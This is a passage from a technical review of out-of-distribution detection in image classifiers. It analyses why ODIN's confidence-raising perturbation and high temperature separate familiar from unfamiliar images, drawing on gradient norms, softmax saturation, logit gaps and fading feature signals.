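Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of the perturbation step for a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the unfamiliar set. The step reduced FPR95 from 45.5% to 7.7%. In a stronger version of the detector, which combines scores from several layers, it reduced FPR95 from 8.6% to 3.6%. These effects are larger and cleaner than any that can be extracted from the ODIN paper, and they seem to strongly support the idea that familiar images respond more.

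In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) measured how far a small confidence-raising step moved each image's features, summing the absolute changes. The features of the unfamiliar images, house numbers from SVHN, moved further than those of the familiar images from CIFAR-10. The step therefore brought the house numbers closer to a class and raised their confidence more than it did for the familiar images.

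Detection improved because larger steps overshot. As ε grew, the average distance of the house numbers fell to a minimum and then climbed steeply. At ε = 0.01 it was well above its original value, while the average distance of the CIFAR-10 images was still below its own original value. For example, if each image is a point on a line with the class average at zero, a familiar image at 2 that moves 1 toward zero ends at 1, so its squared distance falls from 4 to 1. An unfamiliar image at 3 that moves 8 in the same direction ends at −5, so its squared distance rises from 9 to 25. The more responsive image ends up looking less familiar only because it moved too far.

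Kamoi and Kobayashi repeated the analysis for other networks and datasets. In some of these, the step moved the familiar images' features more, as Liang and colleagues describe, but did not improve detection. Although the Mahalanobis detector adopts ODIN's formula, its step improves detection only when unfamiliar images are more sensitive. Better detection after a confidence-raising step therefore does not show which group responded more.

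### Choosing the step size from familiar images alone

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, wanted a detector that needs no unfamiliar images for tuning. They relied on the observation of Liang and colleagues to choose ε. If familiar images gain more than unfamiliar ones, they argued, a step that greatly raises the familiar scores should be enough to separate the groups. Their rule picks the step size that gives the highest total score on a validation set of familiar images:

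ε* = argmax_ε Σ_{x in validation set} S(x′)

where S stands for whatever score the detector uses. They tried six values, from 0.0025 to 0.08, each double the one before. Because so coarse a grid can overshoot the true maximum, they suggest halving the chosen value as a remedy.

The rule sums scores only over familiar images, so it assumes that they gain more confidence than unfamiliar ones. It also chooses steps outside the range in which the gradient norm determines the gain. Under the first-order expansion, the score keeps rising with ε, so the rule would always choose the largest value on the grid. It can choose a smaller value only where the expansion has failed and familiar scores have stopped rising. Results obtained with this rule therefore concern fairly large steps and provide little evidence about slopes at the unaltered image.

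Hsu and colleagues also redesigned the classifier so that each logit is a ratio, f_i(x) = h_i(x)/g(x), and the network learns both h_i and g (this g is a single number for each image, not the gradient above). Their detector scores an image by its largest h_i instead of by a softmax probability. In one version, h_i is the cosine of the angle between the image's features and a learned vector for class i. They tested a 34-layer ResNet of this kind with and without the step, on Liang and colleagues' seven unfamiliar sets plus SVHN. For the network trained on CIFAR-100, the step raised the average AUROC over the eight sets from 94.2% to 96.2%, although it slightly lowered the AUROC on SVHN. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, the average hardly changed (97.9% without the step and 97.8% with it), and the AUROC fell on three of the eight sets.

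The rule did not work well for ODIN's own score on CIFAR-10. Hsu and colleagues fixed T at 1000, chose ε by their rule and compared the result with the plain softmax baseline. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC was lower than the baseline's on five of the eight unfamiliar sets. With the 34-layer ResNet, it was lower on all six sets of photographs, and on SVHN it dropped from 87.7% to 63.9%. On CIFAR-100, the same procedure beat the baseline on every set with both networks. These comparisons change temperature and step together. The step is the more likely cause of the poor CIFAR-10 results, because temperature alone had helped Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, but those were different networks.

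### More recent uses and measurements

Later papers have used this observation, but not always in the same form. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) states it as Liang and colleagues did and builds a variant called I-ODIN, which changes only the input values with the steepest slopes. To first order, the gain is ε times the sum of those slopes. This is smaller than the gain from changing every value, but it could separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs better if they differ mainly in their steepest slopes. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) instead describes ODIN as based on the intuition that unfamiliar inputs may be more sensitive, which is the reverse of what Liang and colleagues measured.

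A direct measurement from 2025 seems to support the reversed version. Chen and colleagues measured how far the softmax score moved after one gradient step in the direction that lowers it. In a network trained for robustness, the scores of unfamiliar images moved further than those of CIFAR-10 images. In a separate comparison with ε = 0.001, the scores of familiar images barely moved in a CIFAR-10 network and moved more in networks with more classes.

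To first order, a step that lowers log S changes it by the same amount as the opposite step would raise it, ε‖g‖₁. A larger loss for unfamiliar images therefore suggests that they have larger gradient norms, and the result can't be dismissed just because the step goes the other way. But Chen and colleagues compared whole groups on the ordinary softmax score, without matching images by their starting scores. Most familiar images start near 1 on that score, where the slopes are small. Liang and colleagues compared whole groups at T = 1000, and at T = 1 they report only the comparison at equal scores. As in the invented example above, unfamiliar images can have the larger average norm at T = 1 even if familiar images have the larger norm at every score.

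Chen and colleagues also did not always take steps small enough for the expansion to be accurate. The scores of many unfamiliar images rose after a large step in the direction that should lower them. Their network also differs in that it was trained for robustness, which aims to keep confidence on familiar images stable. However, they report that the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images has the same direction in ordinarily trained networks.

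Chen and colleagues also compared ODIN with the plain softmax score on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, using the test sets from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. ODIN's average AUROC was lower, at 86.3% against 89.8%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the step, which they think raises the confidence of unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones, while leaving familiar images, already close to the maximum, unchanged. But this comparison, like Liang and colleagues' headline figure, doesn't separate the effect of the step from that of the temperature.

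*What If the Input is Expanded in OOD Detection?* (2024) does match images by starting score, comparing unfamiliar images that a network classifies too confidently with familiar images of similar confidence. It finds that the unfamiliar ones lose more confidence under the same image corruption. The paper links this loss to fine, high-frequency detail, because the network's confidence seems to depend more on such detail when images are unfamiliar. This result is the opposite of Liang and colleagues' second observation, but the perturbation is different. A corruption doesn't follow the gradient of the individual image, so it can lower the confidence of unfamiliar images more even if familiar images have the larger ‖g‖₁.

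## How the result depends on the measure of confidence

Novak and colleagues found that a network's class probabilities at T = 1 respond less to random noise when the input is near the training data. Liang and colleagues found that the softmax score at T = 1000 usually responds more to the confidence-raising step on familiar images. These results are compatible because they concern different outputs and different perturbations. Changing either can reverse which inputs respond more, even within one network.

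### How temperature enters the gradient

The logarithm of the softmax score is

log S(x; T) = f_ŷ(x)/T − log Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T)

where ŷ is again the class with the largest logit. The gradient of the first term is ∇f_ŷ/T. The gradient of the second is an average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities and divided by T. Write p_i for the probability of class i at temperature T. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the two terms combine into

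∇ₓ log S = (1/T) · Σ_{i ≠ ŷ} p_i · ∇ₓ[f_ŷ − f_i]

So the slopes of log S depend on the slopes of the gaps between the top logit and each of the others, and gaps to more probable classes count for more.

A steep slope in the gap between logits can be evidence that confidence is sensitive to the input, but a steep slope in a single logit is not. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, consider an input value that raises every logit at the same rate. However high that rate is, the input value has no effect on any probability. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) makes the more general point that adding the same function of the image to all the logits can change their gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss or its gradient.

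In the earlier example with logits 6, 2 and 1, the two lower classes have probabilities of 0.0179 and 0.0066 at T = 1, so the gap to the runner-up gets 73% of the weight. At T = 1000 the two gaps have almost exactly equal weight. Temperature therefore affects the direction of the confidence-raising step as well as the size of the gain. Raising it from 1 to 1000 changes the step from one that mainly pushes the top class away from the runner-up to one that pushes it away from all the other classes about equally.

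### Saturation at T = 1

The weights p_i in the formula sum to 1 − S, which can be taken out as a factor:

∇ₓ log S = ((1 − S)/T) · Σ_{i ≠ ŷ} r_i · ∇ₓ[f_ŷ − f_i], with r_i = p_i/(1 − S)

The new weights r_i sum to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the gap gradients. At T = 1, the 1-norm of the gradient is at most (1 − S) times the 1-norm of the steepest gap's gradient. For a saturated input, the gradient's norm is therefore close to zero unless the gaps are extremely steep there.

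Divided by T, the average is the gradient of the log-odds, log(S/(1 − S)), which unlike S has no ceiling. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) proves the same relation for language models, which choose the next token much as a classifier chooses a class. For ten classes at T = 1, its bounds put the length of the log-odds gradient with respect to the logits between 1.05 and 1.41, however confident the model is. The gradient of log S is 1 − S times as long, so it vanishes as S approaches 1. The paper takes gradients with respect to a model's parameters, but the algebra is the same for pixels. In both cases the lower bound covers only the step from logits to log-odds, so the log-odds can still be flat in the pixels if the logits are.

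Three ways of reporting the same confidence therefore multiply the same average gap gradient by very different factors at T = 1:

| Softmax score S | Factor for S | Factor for log S | Factor for the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |

An image at 0.9999 needs gaps 1,000 times as steep as an image at 0.9 to have the same slope in log S.

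At a fixed temperature, the choice of measure makes no difference to a detector, because it changes neither the direction of the step nor the order of the images. It can change which image gained more, but only if the two start with different scores, because the factor is the same for images with equal scores. The matched-score observation of Liang and colleagues is therefore much more robust than any comparison of whole groups at T = 1. It holds for S, log S and the log-odds, and it implies that familiar images have steeper log-odds on average than unfamiliar images with the same score.

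Comparing whole groups at T = 1 can easily give the opposite result. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes unfamiliar inputs as often having larger input gradients of the loss (−log S at T = 1) at the predicted label. (It attributes this measure to GradNorm, which uses weight gradients instead.) The factor 1 − S could make this true without contradicting what Liang and colleagues found at T = 1000.

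The step alone, at T = 1, improved detection in their experiments even though saturation leaves most familiar images with almost no confidence to gain. This is possible because FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring familiar images, which are also the least saturated. A step can raise their scores above those of unfamiliar images that started at similar levels, while the typical familiar image, already far above the threshold, barely changes.

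### The logit gap at high temperatures

As T grows, all N probabilities approach 1/N, and the gradient formula becomes

∇ₓ log S ≈ ((N − 1)/(N·T)) · ∇ₓU₁

where U₁ is the logit gap. For ten classes at T = 1000, the multiplier is about 0.0009. This is not large. At T = 1, an image with a score of 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.1. What the high temperature does is make the multiplier nearly the same for every image, so that a comparison of gradient norms becomes a comparison of how steeply the logit gap changes.

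Liang and colleagues worked out how the score itself approaches this limit. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(f_ŷ/T) gives

S = 1 / Σ_i exp(−[f_ŷ − f_i]/T)

Expanding each exponential to second order then gives

S ≈ 1 / (N − (N − 1) · [U₁/T − U₂/(2T²)])

with U₂ = (1/(N − 1)) · Σ_{i ≠ ŷ} [f_ŷ − f_i]²

A larger U₁ raises the score and a larger U₂ lowers it. At a given temperature T, the approximation ranks images by U₁ − U₂/(2T), so U₂ affects the ranking less as T rises.

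U₂ equals the square of U₁ plus the variance of the individual gaps. If two images have the same U₁, the one whose lower logits are more spread out has the larger U₂. Liang and colleagues found that this tends to be the familiar image. They suggest this is because some classes share features while others don't. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image of a dog had a "cat" logit close to its "dog" logit and a much lower "truck" logit, whereas a Tiny ImageNet crop had one large logit and nine others close to one another.

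In an invented example, a dog photograph has a gap of 2 to "cat" and 6.5 to each of the other eight classes, while an unfamiliar image has nine gaps of 6. Both have U₁ = 6, but U₂ is 38 for the dog and 36 for the unfamiliar image. The expansion is inaccurate at T = 1 because the gaps are not small compared with T, but the exact scores are 0.872 for the dog and 0.978 for the unfamiliar image. At T = 1000, both scores are 0.1005. Raising the temperature therefore removes the familiar image's disadvantage before either image is perturbed.

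The expansion also helps to explain why temperatures above about 100 brought little further benefit. At T = 100, the U₂ term is already small compared with the U₁ term. If all the gaps equal 12, it is 6% as large at T = 100 and 0.6% as large at T = 1000.

It is debatable whether the score at T = 1000 still measures confidence, so the finding at that temperature is better read as one about logit gaps. Salehi and colleagues contrast ODIN with calibration, which uses a much milder temperature to make the score match the probability of being right. They caution that ODIN's score may no longer be meaningful as a measure of confidence. For example, if there are ten classes and the top logit exceeds each of the others by 12, ODIN's score is 0.101, while the ordinary softmax score is above 0.9999.

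*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025; a different team from ODIN's) skips the softmax and uses U₁ itself as the detection score. The paper tests this score mainly on CLIP, a model that compares images with text descriptions of the classes. Familiar images had higher top logits and lower remaining logits than unfamiliar ones, so their gaps were larger. The lowest logits overlapped heavily between the two groups, and leaving them out improved the score. A very high temperature gives those uninformative logits the same weight as the logits closest to the top one, which could be a drawback with hundreds of classes.

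They also argue that the logit gap is guaranteed to outperform the softmax score once T exceeds 2(N − 1), and that its lead widens as T rises. The second claim seems to conflict with the ODIN paper's proof that T·(N − 1/S) tends to (N − 1)·U₁ as T grows. This quantity rises with S, so at very high temperatures the two scores rank images almost identically, and any lead should shrink to zero.

### The same logits with opposite verdicts

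Suppose a network has ten classes and, for each of two images, the nine lower logits are equal. The familiar image starts with a logit gap of 12 and the unfamiliar one with a gap of 6. A step raises the gaps to 16.2 and 8.1. The score is then S = 1/(1 + 9·exp(−U₁/T)), which gives:

| Measure | Familiar image | Gain | Unfamiliar image | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap U₁ | 12 → 16.2 | 4.2 | 6 → 8.1 | 2.1 |
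| S at T = 1000 | 0.10109 → 0.10147 | 0.00038 | 0.10054 → 0.10073 | 0.00019 |
| S at T = 5 | 0.551 → 0.739 | 0.189 | 0.269 → 0.360 | 0.090 |
| S at T = 1 | 0.999945 → 0.999999 | 0.000054 | 0.978 → 0.997 | 0.019 |

The familiar image gains twice as much confidence as the unfamiliar one at T = 1000, but the unfamiliar image gains about 350 times as much as the familiar one at T = 1. The network's response is the same in both rows, and when the lower logits are equal, the direction of the step is also the same at every temperature. The familiar image gains so little at T = 1 because its confidence could rise by at most 0.000055, and the step raised it by nearly that much.

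In this example, which image responds more strongly switches at a moderate temperature, about T = 3.5. The result can also change at a fixed temperature if confidence is measured differently. At T = 1, the log-odds rise by 4.2 for the familiar image and 2.1 for the unfamiliar one, the same amounts as the logit gap. As a percentage of the starting gap, both images rise by 35%.

The familiar image has the higher score in every row, before and after the step, so a detector would rank the two images the same way in each case. Two measures can therefore give opposite results about which image gains more and still be equally good for detection.

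The example also shows that the gradient norm can be a poor guide to the gain at T = 1. For the unfamiliar image, the multiplier 1 − S is 0.022, so the gradient gives a predicted rise in log S of 0.022 × 2.1 = 0.046. The actual rise is 0.019, because the multiplier shrinks as the gap grows. At T = 1000 the softmax is almost linear over changes of this size, and the predicted rise for the familiar image (0.00378) is nearly identical to the actual rise (0.00377). So even if the logits were linear in the pixels, the input with the larger gradient could have the smaller gain at T = 1.

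The contrast is greatest very far from the data, where Ulmer and Cinà showed that probability slopes can vanish. In the earlier two-class example with logits 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂, a step of size ε always raises the logit gap by 3ε, but its effect on the probabilities at T = 1 approaches zero as x₁ grows.

### Stable probabilities near the training data

Saturation can explain the low Jacobian norms that Novak and colleagues measured near training digits. The Jacobian's row for the top class contains the factor S(1 − S), which approaches zero as S approaches 1, and the other rows shrink too.

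In an appendix, Novak and colleagues derive how strong this effect should be. They take p_y, the probability of the true class, and J_y, the row of the Jacobian that holds its slopes. They then assume that the gradient of every logit has about the same squared length, M, for every class and every input. They also leave out the products of different logits' gradients, which amounts to treating those gradients as perpendicular. The result is

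√(N·M/(N − 1)) · p_y(1 − p_y) ≲ ‖J_y‖₂ ≲ √(2M) · p_y(1 − p_y)

For ten classes, the upper bound is only about a third higher than the lower bound. If the assumptions hold, the sensitivity of the true class's probability depends almost entirely on that probability. Novak and colleagues checked this on 1,000 test images with a CIFAR-10 network and found that the norm closely followed the loss, −log p_y.

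The probabilities can therefore be flatter near the training data even if the logits are not. If p_y is 0.9999 at a training digit and 0.9 a little further along the ellipse, the factor p_y(1 − p_y) rises from 0.0001 to 0.09, which makes the slopes of the probability 900 times as steep with no change in the slopes of the logits. The same factor accounts for the misclassified images with tiny Jacobian norms. When one wrong class has nearly all the probability, every class probability is close to 0 or 1, so all of them are flat.

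According to a footnote in the paper, the Jacobian of the logits predicted test performance less well than the Jacobian of the probabilities. This fits the idea that much of the useful signal came from the network's confidence. The logit Jacobian may also predict less well because it includes changes common to all the logits, which don't affect the prediction. Novak and colleagues don't show the logit results, and a correlation with test performance wouldn't show whether logit gaps are steeper near the data or away from it. Their probability Jacobians are therefore compatible with steeper logit gaps at familiar images.

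Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, found that the input gradients of the loss shrank on training images during training but grew on test images. They suggest that, away from the training points, a network's gradients may return to what they were like before training. Saturation could also explain some of the difference, because the gradient of the loss includes the factor 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This factor goes to zero on training images the network has fitted and stays near 1 on test images it confidently gets wrong.

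### Random and chosen perturbations

The other difference between the two studies is the perturbation. As before, g is the gradient of log S. Moving every input value by ε with random signs typically changes log S by ε · ‖g‖₂, as does noise of that size, while the confidence-raising step increases it by ε · ‖g‖₁. For a CIFAR-10 image, the ratio of the second effect to the first can be up to about 55, which requires every entry of g to have the same size. If the entries followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the ratio would be about 44.

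Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, turn the ratio into a more intuitive quantity:

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)²

PR₁ acts as an effective number of input values that contribute to the gradient. It is 1 if only one value has a nonzero gradient and 3,072 if all the values of a CIFAR-10 image have gradients of equal magnitude. Multiplying the gradient by a constant leaves PR₁ unchanged, so the factor 1 − S cancels out. The spread of the gradient is therefore separate from saturation, and correcting for one does not correct for the other.

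Two invented CIFAR-10 images show how spread can change a ranking, with ε = 0.0014:

| | ‖g‖₂ | Effective number of values | ‖g‖₁ | Typical change, random signs | Gain, chosen signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 10 | 300 | 173 | 0.014 | 0.24 |
| Image B | 6 | 2,000 | 268 | 0.008 | 0.38 |

Image A is more sensitive to random changes, but image B gains more confidence from the step chosen to raise it. If familiar images resembled B and unfamiliar images resembled A, a study using noise and a study using the confidence-raising step would reach opposite but correct conclusions about which images respond more strongly.

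It is less clear how much real gradients differ in spread. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 with various penalties and forms of adversarial training. Across these networks, the average 1-norm of the loss gradient was almost exactly proportional to the average 2-norm. This suggests that the spread is fairly stable and that a difference anywhere near 55-fold between groups of ordinary images is unlikely. But when Mehouachi and Jabari trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, PR₁ fell sharply at the onset of catastrophic overfitting. In this failure of adversarial training, a network suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks but still withstands one-step attacks. So the spread does depend on how the network was trained, at least in unusual cases.

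Both papers studied only familiar images, and averages over a test set could hide differences between individual images. Liang and colleagues report only the 1-norm. The larger norm for their familiar images could come from steeper slopes, slopes spread over more pixels, or both.

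## Explanations from larger logit gaps and weaker signals

At high temperatures, the gain from the confidence-raising step depends on how steeply the logit gap changes with the pixels. Temperature doesn't explain why this slope is usually steeper at familiar inputs. One explanation is that familiar inputs have larger logit gaps, which require steeper slopes. Another is that unfamiliar inputs produce a weaker signal in the network, so changing them has less effect on the output.

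### Wide gaps and steep logits

A wider logit gap keeps lowering the training loss long after the network has learned to classify an image correctly. If the image's nine lower logits are equal, its loss is log(1 + 9·exp(−U₁)), which is 0.022 for a gap of 6 and 0.00006 for a gap of 12, and never reaches zero.

Familiar images outside the training set tend to have wide gaps too. Liang and colleagues found this for their DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, and suggested that the wide gaps reflect the network's greater confidence on familiar images. Later work on logit distributions by Liang, Hou and colleagues indicates how consistent the difference is. Their logit-gap score had an average AUROC of 90.6% for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, over six near and far unfamiliar sets. The average was 79% for CLIP, with ImageNet as the familiar set and three difficult unfamiliar sets.

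Simon-Gabriel and colleagues remark that a wider gap takes larger logit gradients to cross. They cite an inequality by Hein and Andriushchenko that makes this precise. Write D_k for the gap between the top logit and the logit of class k, and suppose that changing each input value by at most r is enough for class k to catch up. On the straight path from the original image to the altered one, D_k falls from its starting value to zero. The total fall can't exceed r times the largest 1-norm of the gradient on the way, so somewhere within that distance

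‖∇D_k‖₁ ≥ D_k(x)/r

For example, if an image has a logit gap of 12 and changes class when its pixels move by 0.5% of their range, the gradient norm must reach at least 12/0.005 = 2,400 somewhere nearby.

This supports the first explanation only if familiar and unfamiliar images change class at similar distances. An unfamiliar image with a gap of 6 that changes class at half the distance needs the same norm of 2,400. In addition, the inequality applies to the steepest point near the image, but the gain from a small step depends on the slope at the image itself. The inequality also takes the small distance r as given, so it can't explain why such small changes are enough.

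Training can also widen logit gaps by the same factor for familiar and unfamiliar images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the network's decisions unchanged but changes the loss. If training doubles the weights of a last layer without biases, every logit gap and every slope doubles. This enlarges any existing difference between the two groups but can't create one.

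Some evidence suggests that slopes at familiar images steepen during training. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the loss gradient on test images kept growing while the error rate on those images fell. The factor 1 − p_y in that gradient explains this growth poorly, because its average approaches the falling error rate as a network becomes more certain. The logit gaps themselves probably became steeper, at least at the images the network misclassified. But the experiment included no unfamiliar images for comparison.

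### A lower bound from homogeneity

In a ReLU network without biases (the constants that a layer adds to its outputs), the gap at an image sets a lower limit on the slope at that same image. Multiply every input value by a positive number c. The sums in the first layer grow by the factor c, and the ReLU units pass them on unchanged or block them exactly as before, because no sum has changed sign. The same happens in every later layer, so all the logits grow by the factor c, and

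U₁(c·x) = c·U₁(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives Euler's theorem for this case:

Σ_i x_i · ∂U₁/∂x_i = U₁(x)

The left side can't exceed the largest input value times the sum of the absolute slopes. Therefore

‖∇U₁(x)‖₁ ≥ U₁(x) / max_i |x_i|

This holds because the confidence-raising step at high temperature is, to first order, the change of its size that raises the gap most, so it must raise the gap at least as much as brightening the image does. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening an image by a factor of 1 + ε changes no pixel by more than ε and raises the gap by ε·U₁.

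A wider gap guarantees a steeper slope in this sense, but the guarantee is weak. With pixel values up to 1, a gap of 12 guarantees a norm of only 12. At ODIN's typical ε of 0.0014, a norm of 12 raises the gap by 0.017, and raising it by 1 would take a norm of about 714. The inequality in the previous section required a norm of 2,400 near an image that changes class at 0.5% of the pixel range, which is 200 times the norm guaranteed here.

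The true norm can exceed the bound by any amount because slopes of opposite sign can cancel. If the gap is 10x₁ − 8x₂ and both inputs equal 1, the gap and the bound are both 2, but the norm, which is the sum of the absolute slopes, is 18. Brightening the image raises both inputs, so their effects on the gap mostly cancel, while the confidence-raising step raises x₁ and lowers x₂, so their effects add.

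Adding the step at T = 1000 usually improved detection in Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. If real gradients were close to the minimum, the step would raise every gap by the same 0.14%, provided that each image's brightest value is 1. The order of the images would stay the same, so detection could not improve. The improvement must therefore come from the part of the slope that the bound does not explain.

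Even in a network without biases, the size of the gap does not determine the slope. Halving an image's brightness halves its gap, but the same units stay on, so the gradient does not change. The same small step therefore increases the gap by the same amount for the original and the dimmed image.

Real networks usually have biases, which weaken the bound further. Within one linear region the gap is U₁(x) = v·x + b, where b is the contribution of the biases, and the bound becomes (U₁ − b)/max|x_i|. If b accounts for the whole gap, the bound is zero. Many networks also receive standardised pixel values, but this changes the numbers only slightly. For example, subtracting 0.5 from each value and dividing by 0.25 gives inputs between −2 and 2. Without biases, a gap of 12 then requires a norm of at least 24 per unit of the original pixel scale.

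### Testing the gap explanation at equal scores

If the size of the gap determined the slope, two images with the same softmax score at T = 1000 would have almost the same gradient norm. At this temperature, the score ranks images almost exactly by U₁, with a small correction of U₂/(2T). If two images have the same score and their values of U₂ differ by 40, their gaps differ by only 0.02, or 0.25% for gaps of about 8.

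But Liang and colleagues found larger norms for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones with the same score, and a difference of 0.25% would hardly be visible in their plots. Something other than the size of the gap must therefore make the slopes steeper.

At T = 1, equal scores no longer imply equal gaps, so the gap explanation might seem safer there. In fact it fares worse. At that temperature, the slope of the log-odds is an average of the slopes of the individual gaps, in which the most probable rival classes count most. In a network without biases, the same argument as before gives a lower bound for this slope, with the weighted average of the gaps in place of U₁. Take an invented familiar image that has one close rival class, like the dog that resembles a cat, and an unfamiliar image with nine equal rivals:

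| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps to the other nine classes | One of 2.2, eight of 12 | Nine of 4.4 |
| Softmax score at T = 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Logit gap U₁ | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| Weighted average gap at T = 1 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

The familiar image has the larger U₁, but its relevant gap at T = 1 is half the unfamiliar image's. The bound therefore guarantees that the unfamiliar image has the steeper slope. Liang and colleagues nevertheless found that familiar images had larger norms than unfamiliar ones with equal scores at T = 1 as well.

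A modified version of the explanation could still be consistent with this test. Matching by score selects familiar images with unusually small gaps and unfamiliar images with unusually large ones. A familiar image with a gap of 6 may lie close to others with gaps of 12, in which case the gap must rise steeply between them. On this view, the slope depends on the gaps an image could reach nearby, which its own gap predicts poorly. Neither the bound nor the equal-score measurement can test this conjecture.

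The size of the logit gap may still contribute to the difference in response between typical familiar and unfamiliar images at T = 1000, because their gaps differ. But it doesn't explain the difference in response at equal scores, which is what matters for detection.

### Signals that fade from layer to layer

The second explanation starts with how each layer of the network takes a list of numbers, called features, from the layer before, multiplies them by a matrix of weights, adds biases and applies ReLU. The weight matrix produces a strong signal for features that point in some directions and a weak signal, or none, for features that point in others. For example, a unit with weights (10, 0) produces a signal of 30 from the features (3, 1), but a signal of only 5 from the features (0.5, 3.1), which are almost equally long.

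Kang and colleagues proposed this as the reason why outputs on shifted data approach a constant. They tested it on a four-layer MNIST network with rotated digits and on a 20-layer ResNet with noisy CIFAR-10 images, and took two measurements:

- the average squared size of the signal (the features multiplied by the weights), relative to its size on the training distribution
- the share of the features that lies in the directions to which the next weight matrix responds most strongly

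Both fell as the rotation or noise increased. The signal shrank mainly in the later layers, where the shrinkage accumulated from layer to layer. Kang and colleagues saw the same trends in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches and artistic renditions. They also found similar trends in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

Once the signal has faded, the biases largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues calculated the network's output with the signal at one of its last layers set to exactly zero, and it was close to the best constant prediction. If all classes are equally common, that prediction gives them equal logits, so the logit gap is zero. This is a good explanation for why unfamiliar images have smaller gaps.

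As inputs become less familiar, the output approaches whatever constant the biases produce, which need not be small. For example, in networks that predict a number together with its variance, the predicted variance rose on less familiar inputs, because a high variance is the cautious prediction when the input is uninformative.

Kang and colleagues also support the mechanism with a theorem about deep ReLU networks without biases, trained to separate two classes. Earlier results show that gradient descent with very small steps favours solutions with small weights. In deep and wide networks, each weight matrix of such a solution is close to rank one, so it responds mainly to one direction. If the features of unfamiliar inputs have almost no component along that direction in even one layer, the final output is small. The theorem does not prove that real unfamiliar images meet this condition,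 but the measurements support that hypothesis for the shifts tested.

Unlike the shifts used to test ODIN, most of these keep the same classes and only change how the examples look. A house number shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier has no correct class, and its features might weaken more or less than those of a noisy image of a car.

### When the signal does not fade

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. The first is a set of MNIST digits altered by the fast gradient sign method. These images were less familiar than the originals, but their features were larger throughout the network and their predictions were further from the constant. They suggest this happens because the method aligns the features more closely with the weights.

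This exception matters because the confidence-raising step is also a gradient-sign step. If such a step can strengthen the signal of an altered digit, it might also strengthen the faded signal of an unfamiliar image. Small features show that the image currently produces little signal, but not how much a well-chosen change could add.

The second exception is a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces shrank the features in one of its layers, but impulse noise, which corrupts individual pixels, enlarged them and moved the predictions away from the constant. The network also predicted higher ages for noisier faces, and Kang and colleagues suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce a strong signal if it contains something the network responds to.

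Newer networks provide more counterexamples. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), a study of 44 ImageNet classifiers including many vision transformers, reports that unfamiliar images do not generally have shorter feature vectors just before the logits. In some pretrained networks, natural photographs from outside ImageNet's classes had longer feature vectors than ImageNet images, while black or single-coloured images often had short ones. Müller and Hein attribute earlier reports that unfamiliar images generally have shorter vectors mostly to simple networks and very long training.

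Training matters even when the architecture stays the same. The Mahalanobis detector tends to classify images with short feature vectors as familiar, whether or not they are. Müller and Hein removed this effect by rescaling every vector to length one. Feature length clearly interfered with detection in one version of the transformer ViT-B/16, where rescaling reduced the average FPR95 over five unfamiliar sets from 54.2% to 38.2%. It did not interfere in another version, trained by a different recipe, where rescaling raised FPR95 from 25.7% to 28.3%.

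*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) studies the effect of training recipes more directly by comparing the size, spread and sparsity of features in ResNet-50 classifiers that differ only in how they were trained. It also extends the evaluation to ViT-B/16. The results support the view that many detectors are tuned to the features of convolutional networks and may not transfer well to other architectures. Explanations based on feature size may not transfer well either, since Kang and colleagues made their layer-by-layer measurements on convolutional networks.

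In CLIP, the length of an image's feature vector has no effect on the logits, because CLIP scores each class by the cosine of the angle between that vector and the vector of the class description. The wider logit gaps that Liang, Hou and colleagues found for familiar images in two CLIP transformers, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/14, must therefore come from the direction of the features. This result is only partly comparable with the others because "familiar" here means that the image's class is on the list of descriptions, and CLIP's training data may well have included similar pictures of the "unfamiliar" classes.

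### From a weak signal to a small gradient

A weaker signal from unfamiliar inputs would explain their weaker response to the perturbation only if their input gradients were also smaller. Kang and colleagues measured features and outputs, not input gradients, so the claim that the gradients are smaller is an inference.

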